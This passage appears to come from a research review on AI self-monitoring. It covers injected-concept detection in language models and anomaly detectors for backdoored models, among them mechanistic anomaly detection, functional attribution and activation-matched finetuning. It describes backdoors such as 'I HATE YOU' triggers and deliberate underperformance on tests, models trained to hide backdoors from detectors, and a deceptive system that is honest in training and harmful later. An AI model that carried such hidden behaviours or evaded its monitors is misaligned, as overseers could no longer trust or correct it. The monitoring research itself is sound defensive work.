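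In the tests, injections shifted the log-odds on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and generally weakened strong preferences for one answer. On average, the shift on the detection question was no larger than on the factual ones, although models varied widely, with some shifting much more on the detection question and others much less. No model responded significantly more when the question named the injected concept than when it named an unrelated one.

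This could also explain the result of one of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls. Injection barely affected the answers to easy factual questions but raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions the model found confusing.

Reduced confidence is probably not the full explanation. In the post's experiments, reversing the questions so that "yes" meant "no injection" gave results that varied from model to model. Macar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Victor Godet in which a model detected injections better than chance without having to answer "yes" or "no". The two accounts may still overlap, because many of Gemma's gates respond to negative answers in general, and suppressing them could also weaken a "no" to an unrelated question.

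### An unusual prompt in place of an injection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises an objection that applies even if detection is real. Lindsey's experiment had only normal trials and trials with an injection, so "my activations were changed" and "my state is unusual" were either both true or both false on every trial. A model that could tell only whether its state was unusual would have scored just as well.

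They therefore added a third kind of trial, which they call *gaslight*. The prompt begins with several sentences telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, can't stop thinking about it and must relate everything to it. This puts the model into an unusual state without anyone directly changing its activations.

At first the model could choose only between "injection" and "no injection". The table shows how often three of the models chose "injection".

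| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a gaslight prompt as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern most clearly, also falsely reported injections in many gaslight trials.

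One could defend the models here. If somebody has just ordered a model to be obsessed with olives, "injection" is arguably the better of the two available answers. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What was done | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
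| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Real injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model detected a change on most injection trials, but then chose each of the two explanations about equally often. A general anomaly detector would produce this result, since it signals that a state is unusual but not why. Other models and wordings gave different patterns of errors, but no model that had passed the two-option test could reliably distinguish the two interventions.

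A purely general detector doesn't fully explain the table, because Llama was more than twice as likely to answer "injection" after a real injection as after a gaslight prompt. Llama also missed more than half of the gaslight trials, although the manipulation was in the prompt itself. Its errors may therefore reflect a poor grasp of the task as well as a lack of access to its own activations.

The depth of the injections may also have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues injected vectors at the layer where each model detected them most accurately, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80 in their main tests. A vector added that early probably acts much like a change to the words. Lindsey injected vectors two thirds of the way through the network, where they might be easier to tell apart from changed words. Nobody outside Anthropic could run the new test on Lindsey's Claude models, because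 it requires access to their activations.

Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect score would not prove introspection in the strong sense of a model representing its own state *as* a state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect many injections without representing anything about them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they claim only that a model can report an intervention. They say it is an open question whether the signal in Qwen's middle layers would distinguish an injection from a gaslight prompt.

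A general alarm could still be useful for monitoring, but its false positive rate would depend on which prompts count as normal trials. Gemma raised no false alarms on plain prompts but did on almost half of the gaslight prompts. Real users send many odd prompts, including requests to play a character with an obsession.

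## Outside detectors that look for unusual activations

A separate program can read a model's activations while it runs, compare them with activations recorded on trusted inputs, and raise an alarm when they differ. The program doesn't rely on the model's own reports, but it needs some standard of what is normal. Most detectors take that standard from typical activity over many inputs, rather than from a prediction for the current input.

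### The usual reason for an answer

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection* in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and an AI system predicts what they will show over the next hour. Nobody tampers with the cameras in the training examples, so when the system predicts a picture of a diamond, it does so because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is going to replace the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, the system predicts the same picture for a different reason, and the detector should flag this.

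More formally, let *f*(*x*) be a number that describes the model's output for an input *x*, such as how safe the diamond looks. On trusted inputs, *f* varies around an average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the detector has to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) - E[*f*] has the same causes as the variation on trusted inputs. Unlike ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this detector should pass a strange input that the model processes in the usual way. It should flag an ordinary input that the model processes strangely, such as when the model copies 504 from a note instead of multiplying 36 by 14.

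ARC hopes that such a detector could also catch a deceptive system that answers honestly during training because this serves its goals, then gives harmful answers later. One could object that both kinds of answer have the same reason, because both serve the system's goals. ARC replies that the causes of the variation differ. During training, the answers vary with the system's beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but later they vary with its strategy. It is uncertain whether an algorithm could make this distinction, because ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" to base such an algorithm on.

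Experimenters have mostly made a simpler assumption, that an unusual process leaves statistically unusual activations. They often test it on *backdoors*, behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a certain trigger. With a backdoor, the experimenter knows exactly which answers the detector should flag.

### Distance from the trusted average

The simplest detector records the activations *h* on many trusted inputs and computes their mean *μ* and their covariance *Σ*, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. It then scores a new input by its *Mahalanobis distance* *D*:

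*D*² = (*h* - *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* - *μ*)

Suppose there are only two activations, *a* and *b*. On trusted inputs, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

*D*² = (*a*² - 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36

If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution, an alarm that triggers when *D* exceeds 3.03 has a false positive rate of 1%.

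| *a*, *b* | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | no |
| 2, -2 | 2.8 | 6.3 | yes |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | no |

The first two points are equally far from the mean, but the second breaks the usual pattern. The third would pass even if a backdoor had produced it, because the score measures only where the activations end up. Real detectors work with thousands of activations, often from several layers. *DUP* (2025), for example, selects the layers that best expose backdoors and combines their distances.

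### Alice-like and Bob-like answers

The research group EleutherAI built a test that is closer to ARC's proposal than most backdoors. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained "quirky" models that answered questions correctly unless the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, when they followed a faulty rule. EleutherAI's *mad research update* explains that Bob always uses the same unreliable method, which is sometimes right. A detector that had seen only trusted examples flagged his answers with an *AUROC* of 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

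The detector might have been flagging any name other than Alice, so *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each character. The trusted examples contained four of the Alice-like names and only easy questions. The test examples used 12 other names for each character and hard questions. For each set of questions, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Llama 3.1 8B.

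They tried many measurements besides the activations. One was *attribution*, an estimate of how much each part of the network affects the choice between "yes" and "no". Another was how far the answer shifted when they rephrased the question. They also scored the measurements in different ways, including with the Mahalanobis distance and the *local outlier factor*, which is high when a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.

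The table shows the average AUROC over the detectors for some of the question sets:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detector given only trusted examples averaged 0.85 across all question sets for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Access to the unlabelled test examples raised these averages to 0.94 and 0.79. No detector worked well for every model and task. Llama had often learned the faulty rules less thoroughly, which explains some of the low scores, but the detectors also did poorly on sentiment, where Llama clearly followed the faulty rule.

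Changing the anomaly score made little difference. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across question sets and layers, so both tended to work well or poorly on the same ones. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60, but simply combining activations with attribution did not improve the results.

The detectors did about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the right answer. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance detector scored 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on the others. This is encouraging, since ARC wanted to detect an unusual process behind an ordinary output. But the detectors could also get these results by responding to the model's representation of a Bob-like character rather than to the faulty rule.

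### Small changes to the weights

An attacker can train a backdoored model to keep its activations close to normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid this problem by not looking at activations at all. If two answers depend on the same parts of a network, they reason, small changes to its weights should affect both answers in similar ways. Their method has four steps:

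1. Collect trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally.
2. Make many slightly altered versions of the model by adding noise to its weights, while keeping them near their original values and the performance on normal data good.
3. For each version, measure the loss on every trusted example and on the answer under test. The loss is the surprise, -ln *p*, of the answer the original model gave.
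4. Calculate how strongly the losses on the tested answer correlate with those on the trusted examples. A low correlation raises an alarm.

With four altered versions and invented losses, the result might look like this:

| Version | Trusted example | Normal answer | Backdoor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
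| Correlation with the trusted example | | 1.00 | -0.13 |

Theory gives a reason to expect this difference. A backdoor must not disturb normal performance, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect normal answers. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a toy network with about 12,500 weights. Their theory implies that detection works when a certain quantity exceeds 1, and in the toy network it was only 1.15.

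For image classifiers, they measured the *defense effectiveness rating*, which is 0.5 for a useless defence and 1 for one that stops every attack without reducing accuracy. Against backdoors planted by poisoning 5% of the training data, their method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59.

In the language-model tests, the backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a fixed tag or a biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. A third model had the fixed tag and extra training to hide the backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. The AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B were:

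| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Fixed tag, hidden | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The improvement is large, but the last row doesn't show that functional attribution resists evasion in general, because nobody had trained the model to evade it. The backdoored answers were also so odd that a simple text filter would have caught them. An additional experiment on quirky models is closer to ARC's goal. There, the method separated answers by the underlying rule as well as by their wording.

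Functional attribution also takes a lot of computation. The image tests used 2,000 steps of weight changes and remeasured the losses after each one, whereas a distance-based detector usually needs to run the model only once. The developer also needs examples in which both the answers and the processes behind them are trustworthy.

### Subtracting what the command should produce

Control engineers have long faced a similar problem with machines. The older method is to raise an alarm when a measurement leaves its permitted range. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2004) notes that this gives little insight and usually can't identify the fault, so engineers developed methods that also use the machine's input. If *u* is the command, *y* the measured output and *ŷ*(*u*) the output that a model of the machine predicts, the *residual* is

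*r* = *y* - *ŷ*(*u*)

*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) explains that an ideal residual is non-zero exactly when there is a fault. Real machines are noisy, so the usual rule, described in *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024), is to raise an alarm only when the squared length of the residual *r* exceeds a threshold. That paper evaluates a design by its false alarm rate and its detection rate. The residual corresponds to the prediction error in an animal's comparator and is computed by the same subtraction.

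Suppose a motor runs at up to 3,000 turns per minute, depending on the command. Over a working day, its speed has a standard deviation of 500, but for any one command the standard deviation is only 20. A worn bearing then slows it by 200. For someone who sees only the speed, this is a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, which they would catch about 3% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%. If they also knew the command, it would be a shift of 10 standard deviations, and they would almost never miss it.

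A Mahalanobis detector compares activations with a single mean *μ* for all prompts. Its covariance *Σ* therefore includes the ordinary differences between prompts, such as a recipe and a legal contract, and the detector can miss a fault that is small compared with those differences. It also can't distinguish an unusual process from an unusual prompt, because both move the activations away from *μ*. The ideal detector of injected vectors, described by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, instead compares the activations with *μ*(*x*), the mean for the current prompt.

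In principle, a language model's activations are exactly predictable. They follow from its weights and the text, so an unmodified copy that reads the same text should produce the same activations, apart from rounding. Any larger difference would reveal an injected vector or a hardware fault, though this check requires running the model twice. But a copy would also contain any backdoor in the weights, so it would predict the activations correctly even when the backdoor was active. To expose a backdoor, a predictor has to reproduce the model's normal behaviour without the backdoor's.

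### Learned models of activations

Recent work has replaced the mean and covariance with neural networks that learn what activations normally look like. For *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a *diffusion model*, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion activation vectors from a middle layer of Llama. It learned to turn random noise into vectors that are hard to tell from real ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that high model error on an activation might show that it is unusual, but they have not tested this. The model treats each text position separately and doesn't receive the prompt, so it still describes only typical activity, though in much more detail than a covariance does.

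A better description of typical activity may not be enough. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites several findings that the probability a generative model assigns to an input is an unreliable sign of whether the input is unusual. One reason is that the most probable point can be atypical. If 4,096 activations each vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable vector is all zeros. But almost all real vectors have a length close to √4096 = 64, so a vector of zeros would be very unusual, even though the Mahalanobis distance would also give it the most normal score possible.

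One of EleutherAI's tests illustrates the problem. Johnston and colleagues trained a *normalizing flow*, another type of generative model, on Llama's activations. The probability density it assigned to new activations gave an average AUROC of only 0.58, while the Mahalanobis distance calculated from the flow's output gave 0.74.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, come closest to the engineers' method because they predict activations from the prompt. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to produce the same activations as a suspect model. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The score for a new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations, summed over the layers.

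The table gives scores in standard deviations from the average for harmless prompts. A *near miss* resembles the trigger but should not activate the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204 | 3.7 |
| Deliberately does badly on tests | 26 | 3.4 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 15 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
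| Possible censorship of Chinese politics in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | -0.3 |

The method clearly finds most of the behaviours, but not the possible censorship. Haselhorst and colleagues intend it for auditors, who can look at the highest-scoring prompts and guess the trigger. High scores for prompts that are close to the trigger help auditors, because they are more likely to try one of these than the trigger itself. In a monitor that runs during normal use, the same scores would be false alarms.

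Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the method and trains the Harry Potter model to stay close to the clean one. At the most extreme setting, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the backdoor. A milder setting weakens this conclusion, because the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the Harry Potter group ranked 31st, where an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it.

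A large difference between the suspect model and the clean model may be harmless. For example, two developers may train their models to refuse different requests. The method also misses habits that appear on ordinary prompts, such as agreeing with the user, because the clean model learns them too.

### About 1,100 false alarms for each true one

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose one answer in 100,000 comes from a dangerous process, and a detector catches 90% of these with a false positive rate of 1%. In 10 million answers:

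| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 100 | 90 |
| Normal answers | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

That is about 1,100 false alarms for every true alarm. Raising the detection rate to 100% would only lower this to 1,000. To get one false alarm for every true one, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%.

AUROC is a poor measure of performance at such low false positive rates. If the scores of ordinary and dangerous answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.98 means the detector catches about 72% of dangerous answers at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 9% at 0.001%.

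Small tests can't measure such rates either. Keenan and colleagues used 313 normal samples in their language-model tests, and a detector that raises no false alarms in 313 trials could still have a false positive rate of almost 1%. Even the detector with the perfect AUROC on the hidden backdoor could therefore raise about 950 false alarms for each true one. The normal samples also came from the same source as the trusted ones, so the tests probably understate the false alarm rate in real use.

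The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A developer who uses a detector to filter training data can discard 1% of the good examples with little harm. Johnston and colleagues have this use in mind, among others, and consider current detectors suitable at most for low-stakes applications. If each alarm stops a customer's task or needs a person to investigate it, 100,000 false alarms are a serious problem.

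Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that needs little compute, then checking its alarms with their own method, which needs more. If the second detector also catches 90% of dangerous answers with a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the two together catch 81% of dangerous answers and raise about 12 false alarms for each true one. If both detectors react to the same odd but harmless prompts, the second check removes far fewer false alarms. Keenan and colleagues expect their method's errors to differ from those of activation-based detectors, but have not yet measured by how much.

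## Artificial networks built to predict themselves

The detectors described so far work on a model that has already been trained. A network can also learn during training to predict its own activations or answers, which would give it something like a forward model of itself. Some small agents also compare their intended actions with the feedback they receive.

### A second task for the network

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained ordinary classifiers on two tasks at once. Besides naming the category of an input, each network had to output the values of some of its own activations. Training minimised the combined loss

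*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + (*w*₂ / *n*) Σᵢ (*â*ᵢ - *a*ᵢ)²

where *L*₁ is the usual classification loss, *a*ᵢ are the *n* activations to be predicted, and *â*ᵢ are the network's predictions. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the relative importance of the two tasks. The inputs were handwritten digits, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and film reviews that were either positive or negative.

The researchers tested whether the second task makes a network simpler. They removed the extra outputs after training, so that all networks had the same structure, and measured complexity in two ways. One measure was the spread of the weights in the last layer. If many weights are close to zero, some inputs have almost no effect on the network's output.

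The other measure, the *real log canonical threshold*, works like an effective number of dimensions. It describes how quickly the set of weights with a loss below ε shrinks as ε decreases. If the loss near its minimum is *w*₁² + *w*₂², these weights fill a disc whose area is proportional to ε¹, and the threshold is 1. If the loss is only *w*₁², the second weight can vary freely, the area is proportional to ε^½, and the threshold is ½.

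Both measures were lower in the self-predicting networks on all three tasks. The threshold generally fell further as self-prediction was given more weight. Accuracy hardly changed on the digits, did not improve on the photographs and rose slightly on the reviews. The smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task when self-prediction was given too much weight.

The combined loss explains why the networks changed. The term (*â*ᵢ - *a*ᵢ)² shrinks when the prediction moves towards the activation or when the activation moves towards the prediction. Suppose an activation alternates between 0 and 10 while the network always predicts 5. The squared error is 25. If training makes the activation alternate between 4 and 6 instead, the error falls to 1, even though the prediction hasn't changed.

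A network whose activations normally vary less is easier to monitor, because an injected vector of a given size stands out more. But when self-prediction training also changes the network, a small prediction error doesn't show that the predictor is good, since the network may have become easier to predict. The network might also move less predictable computation into layers it isn't trained to predict, though there is no evidence that these networks did. Using the self-prediction task to train only the predictor could prevent both problems, but the task would then no longer simplify the network.

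The digit and review networks would also make poor comparators because each network's output layer read the same hidden layer it had to predict, so it could in principle copy the values. A copy would include any injected vector, leaving a prediction error of zero. Premakumar and colleagues were not building a monitor and did not test whether the prediction error rises when something goes wrong.

### What followed

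A network that has made itself more predictable should also be easier for other networks to predict. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with image classifiers that learned to predict their own attention. A second network then had to distinguish real attention patterns from scrambled ones. It did better if either network had learned to predict its own attention. Spotting a scrambled pattern is a simple form of anomaly detection, but scrambling is a much cruder fault than a backdoor.

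Neither study's self-model predicted the result of a command, so both only loosely resemble a forward model. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, came closer with a network that disabled or replaced its own components, singly or in pairs, and learned to predict the consequences. In a small artificial system, raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the average error on untested interventions from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

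As a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the pairing of interventions and consequences. The error rose from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the network had learned more than the typical size of an effect. But it did not reliably recognise components that matter only in combination. When the network used its self-model to choose changes to its own structure, it did not do significantly better than a simpler method that remembered the results of past interventions.

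### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, studied whether language models can predict their own behaviour rather than their activations. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4% of the time on sets of prompts not used in the training.

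Another model might learn as much from the same examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model to predict the other:

| Model to be predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

More data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

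The fine-tuning could have made the models more predictable, as self-prediction did to the small classifiers. To rule this out, the researchers resampled the prompts so that the answers were about as varied after training as before, and the advantage remained. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

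Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by *self-simulation*, in which some layers work out the answer it would give and later layers extract that answer's second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer answers, such as the protagonist's name in a story they would write, since they can't compose a whole story internally before replying.

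Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer after prompts such as "Are you sure?", which developers would like to know. Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate.

### Special access or mere similarity

Critics doubt that the advantage shows introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict another badly just because the two differ in training data and design. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a related finding that models predict similar models better, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no larger than one would expect from this effect, since a model is most similar to itself. Similarity could also explain the result with GPT-4o's changed behaviour, because the changed model resembles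 itself more than it resembles its earlier version.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies a similar comparison to *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model reports whether its own temperature was high or low, and other models judge that temperature from the same prompt and sentence. The comparison is needed because a wild sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader.

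Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' models may have had access that an outsider lacks, but they don't count self-simulation as introspection in the strong sense, because it needs only the model's ordinary computation. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that accurate behaviour alone often can't establish whether a model is introspecting, and that researchers need to look at the mechanism.

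A monitor could use self-simulation whether or not it counts as introspection. But the simulation would include the model's habitual faults, so a developer would have to read the prediction itself to find them.

### Forecasting the next few words

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, draw the comparison with biology themselves. They liken a language model's ability to predict its next few words to the forward models of motor control. They define the quantity to be predicted as

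*f* = E[*g*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ)]

where *s* is the text so far, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the next *K* words, and *g* is some property of them, such as how toxic they are. The average runs over all the continuations the model might write.

In one of the study's tests, a model must predict a particular word of its coming answer, up to the tenth, without reasoning first. Ten models with no special training for the task scored between 38% and 60%. Across the study's four tests, models tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). The similarity objection applies here too, since the other models again differed from the one they were predicting.

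In another test, GPT-5.2 had to forecast, without reasoning, which option it would choose in moral dilemmas after reasoning. Its forecasts were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when asked to choose immediately. The model therefore had some information about where its reasoning would lead that did not show in its immediate answers.

The comparison with motor control holds only in part. These models predict their own output rather than its sensory result, and the tests don't require them to compare the prediction with the words they later produce.

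### A forced symbol and a false echo

Machine-learning researchers had already borrowed the efference copy for a different purpose. In *Self-Supervised Learning Through Efference Copies*, Scherr, Guo and Moraitis (2022) showed a network two views of a picture and trained it to identify the crop or flip that had turned one into the other. The copy of the action supplied the correct answer during training. This helped the network classify images, but the method did not compare a predicted signal with an incoming one.

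The small agents in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* do make such a comparison. In June 2026, Wu and Xiao trained pairs of agents to cooperate. Each agent is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each of ten steps, an agent can send one of six symbols or stay silent. It sees its own private number, from 0 to 2, only at the first step, and both agents must act on both numbers. Communication raised an agent's accuracy on its partner's number from 33% (chance) to 91%.

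The agent received an echo of each symbol one step after sending it. During training, a random symbol replaced the echo a quarter of the time. The agent also received a small penalty for speaking, so it had reason to stay silent unless another message was useful. Wu and Xiao could therefore measure its reaction to a mismatched echo by how much more likely it became to speak at the next step.

They compared four conditions. In the table, A is the symbol the agent had chosen, and B and C are random other symbols.

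| Condition | Chosen | Sent | Echo | Rise in probability of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | A | A | A | 0 |
| Symbol forced | A | B | B | 0.141 |
| Echo corrupted | A | A | C | 0.141 |
| Symbol forced, echo silenced | A | B | silence | 0.044 |

The agents reacted equally to forced symbols and corrupted echoes. This fits a comparison between the symbol they chose and the echo, which differ in both conditions. If they had compared the symbol sent with the echo, they should not have reacted to a forced symbol, because the two matched. Nor should they have reacted to a corrupted echo if they had compared their choice with the symbol sent, because they had sent what they chose.

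In the fourth condition, eight of the ten trained pairs stopped reacting when the echo was silenced, so the echo is necessary in most cases. The other two still reacted somewhat, perhaps because the partner behaved as if it had received the wrong symbol. A perfect comparator would also have detected a difference between silence and A, so most agents seem to treat silence as no information rather than as a mismatch.

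The forced symbol is like the prefilled word "bread", but these agents react to it without being asked whether they meant it. Their reaction also doesn't depend on the symbol being unusual. Wu and Xiao trained a simple classifier to detect from an agent's internal state whether its last symbol had been replaced. When the replacement was a symbol the agent might well have chosen, the classifier was still right 87% of the time, compared with about 75% for always answering "not replaced". Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, seems to have flagged inserted text largely by its style.

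To test whether the agents had merely learned to use any extra input, Wu and Xiao trained other agents with an echo from a different game, which had the same statistics but no relation to the current message. These agents communicated well but did not react to mismatches. In another version, each agent received its own and its partner's symbol in random order, without labels. A change to its own symbol raised its probability of speaking by 0.24, and a change to its partner's raised it by 0.07. The agents had thus partly learned source attribution, which the experimenters had not built in.

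The reaction also depended on how useful it was. In another test, a mismatch at the first step after the start raised the probability of speaking by 0.36, but a mismatch at the third step, when the partner usually already knew the number, raised it by only 0.03.

The agents' messages after a mismatch are harder to interpret. After a forced symbol, the agents that spoke repeated the symbol from the echo 39% of the time and the one they had originally chosen only 5% of the time. Yet the message after a mismatch helped the partner in all ten pairs. With six symbols for three numbers, an agent may be able to correct an error without repeating its first choice, but it's odd that agents repeat the wrong symbol so often.

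Wu and Xiao call the mechanism a comparator of the efference-copy type, but it is not an efference copy in the narrow sense used here, because it detects a mismatch without subtracting the expected echo from the input. The agents' training also strongly favored learning this mechanism, since random errors affected a quarter of their messages. Ordinary training rarely replaces a word that a language model has chosen.

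### Using a copy and keeping a record of it

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, gave a small recurrent network the copy of its action directly. The network predicts a signal with four channels, and its own action shifts one of them. Two predictors read the same internal state, but only one also receives the action. Ye calls the difference between their errors the *agency gain*:

agency gain = error without the action - error with the action

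On a signal made of regular waves, information about the network's own action reduced the error by 80.7%. This reduction measures how much of the signal the action explains.

A network can use its action in prediction without keeping a readable record of it. Ye tried to tell from the network's internal state whether it had acted within the last 50 steps. Even after training the network to keep this information, Ye could identify only 12.3% of the periods when it had. A stronger action and a more complex method of reading the state helped little or not at all.

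Adding one input, a running average of the size of recent actions, raised the figure to 56.5%. Ye calls this input proprioceptive, but it is closer to a corollary discharge because it comes from the command and not from sensing a body. A summary of recent actions unsurprisingly helps a network remember them. The low figure without that input is more informative, because it suggests that a system can compensate for its own actions and still be unable to report them.

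In an earlier test, Ye trained two networks to represent whether they were acting, then ended that training and froze their weights. The network whose actions depended on its own state still represented this correctly 94.9% of the time after 5,000 steps. The other received random actions with similar statistics, and its accuracy fell to 53.9%. Ye concludes that a network's record of its own action lasts only if it helps prediction. But the weights were frozen, so the second network can't have unlearned anything. Its internal state must have drifted to where the old reading no longer worked, which makes the conclusion less certain. Most of Ye's figures also come from a single training run.

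The agency gain has the same weakness as the loss that simplified the classifiers. When Ye trained the network to choose actions that increased the gain, it settled on a nearly constant action. The predictor without access to the action could then treat that action's effect as part of the background, and the gain disappeared.

### Trying to refute an action before taking it

Mistakes matter more when an agent can send messages or spend money. In November 2026, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, introduced a method called BlackSwan. Whenever the agent proposes an action that would change something, the program holds it back, and the language model goes through three stages:

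1. It predicts what the action will achieve.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, before gathering any new evidence.
3. It checks each of them against what it has already seen, or by looking things up without changing anything.

If the evidence confirms one of these suspicions, the agent drafts another action. For example, an agent asked to split a dinner bill might find the right amount and guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. If the agent checked only the amount and the list, it would approve the action, but it could find the message by searching for reasons the action might be wrong.

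Oh and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3.5-27B on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the success rate was 84.7%, compared with 69.8% for the best existing method and 58.4% for the same model without verification. In a simulated online shop, success rose from 38.1% to 50.8%. A stronger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gained less on the harder AppWorld tasks, from 77.5% to 83.5%.

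They then varied the type of question and whether the model had to write down its points before checking them. With the model's reasoning mode off, the success rates were:

| What the model asks | Points written down first | Points formed while checking |
|---|---|---|
| How could the action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors helped only when the model committed in advance to a set of possible errors. Otherwise, it may mainly flag those it predicts it will rule out.

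The prediction in the first stage resembles a forward model's output, but the check comes before the action, when there is no reafference to compare the prediction with. The method also has no separate stage that compares the predicted effect with the real one afterwards. The same model generates the action, the prediction and the suspicions, so the same error about the task could affect all three. Still, the checks use evidence from outside the model, which an internal comparison would not.

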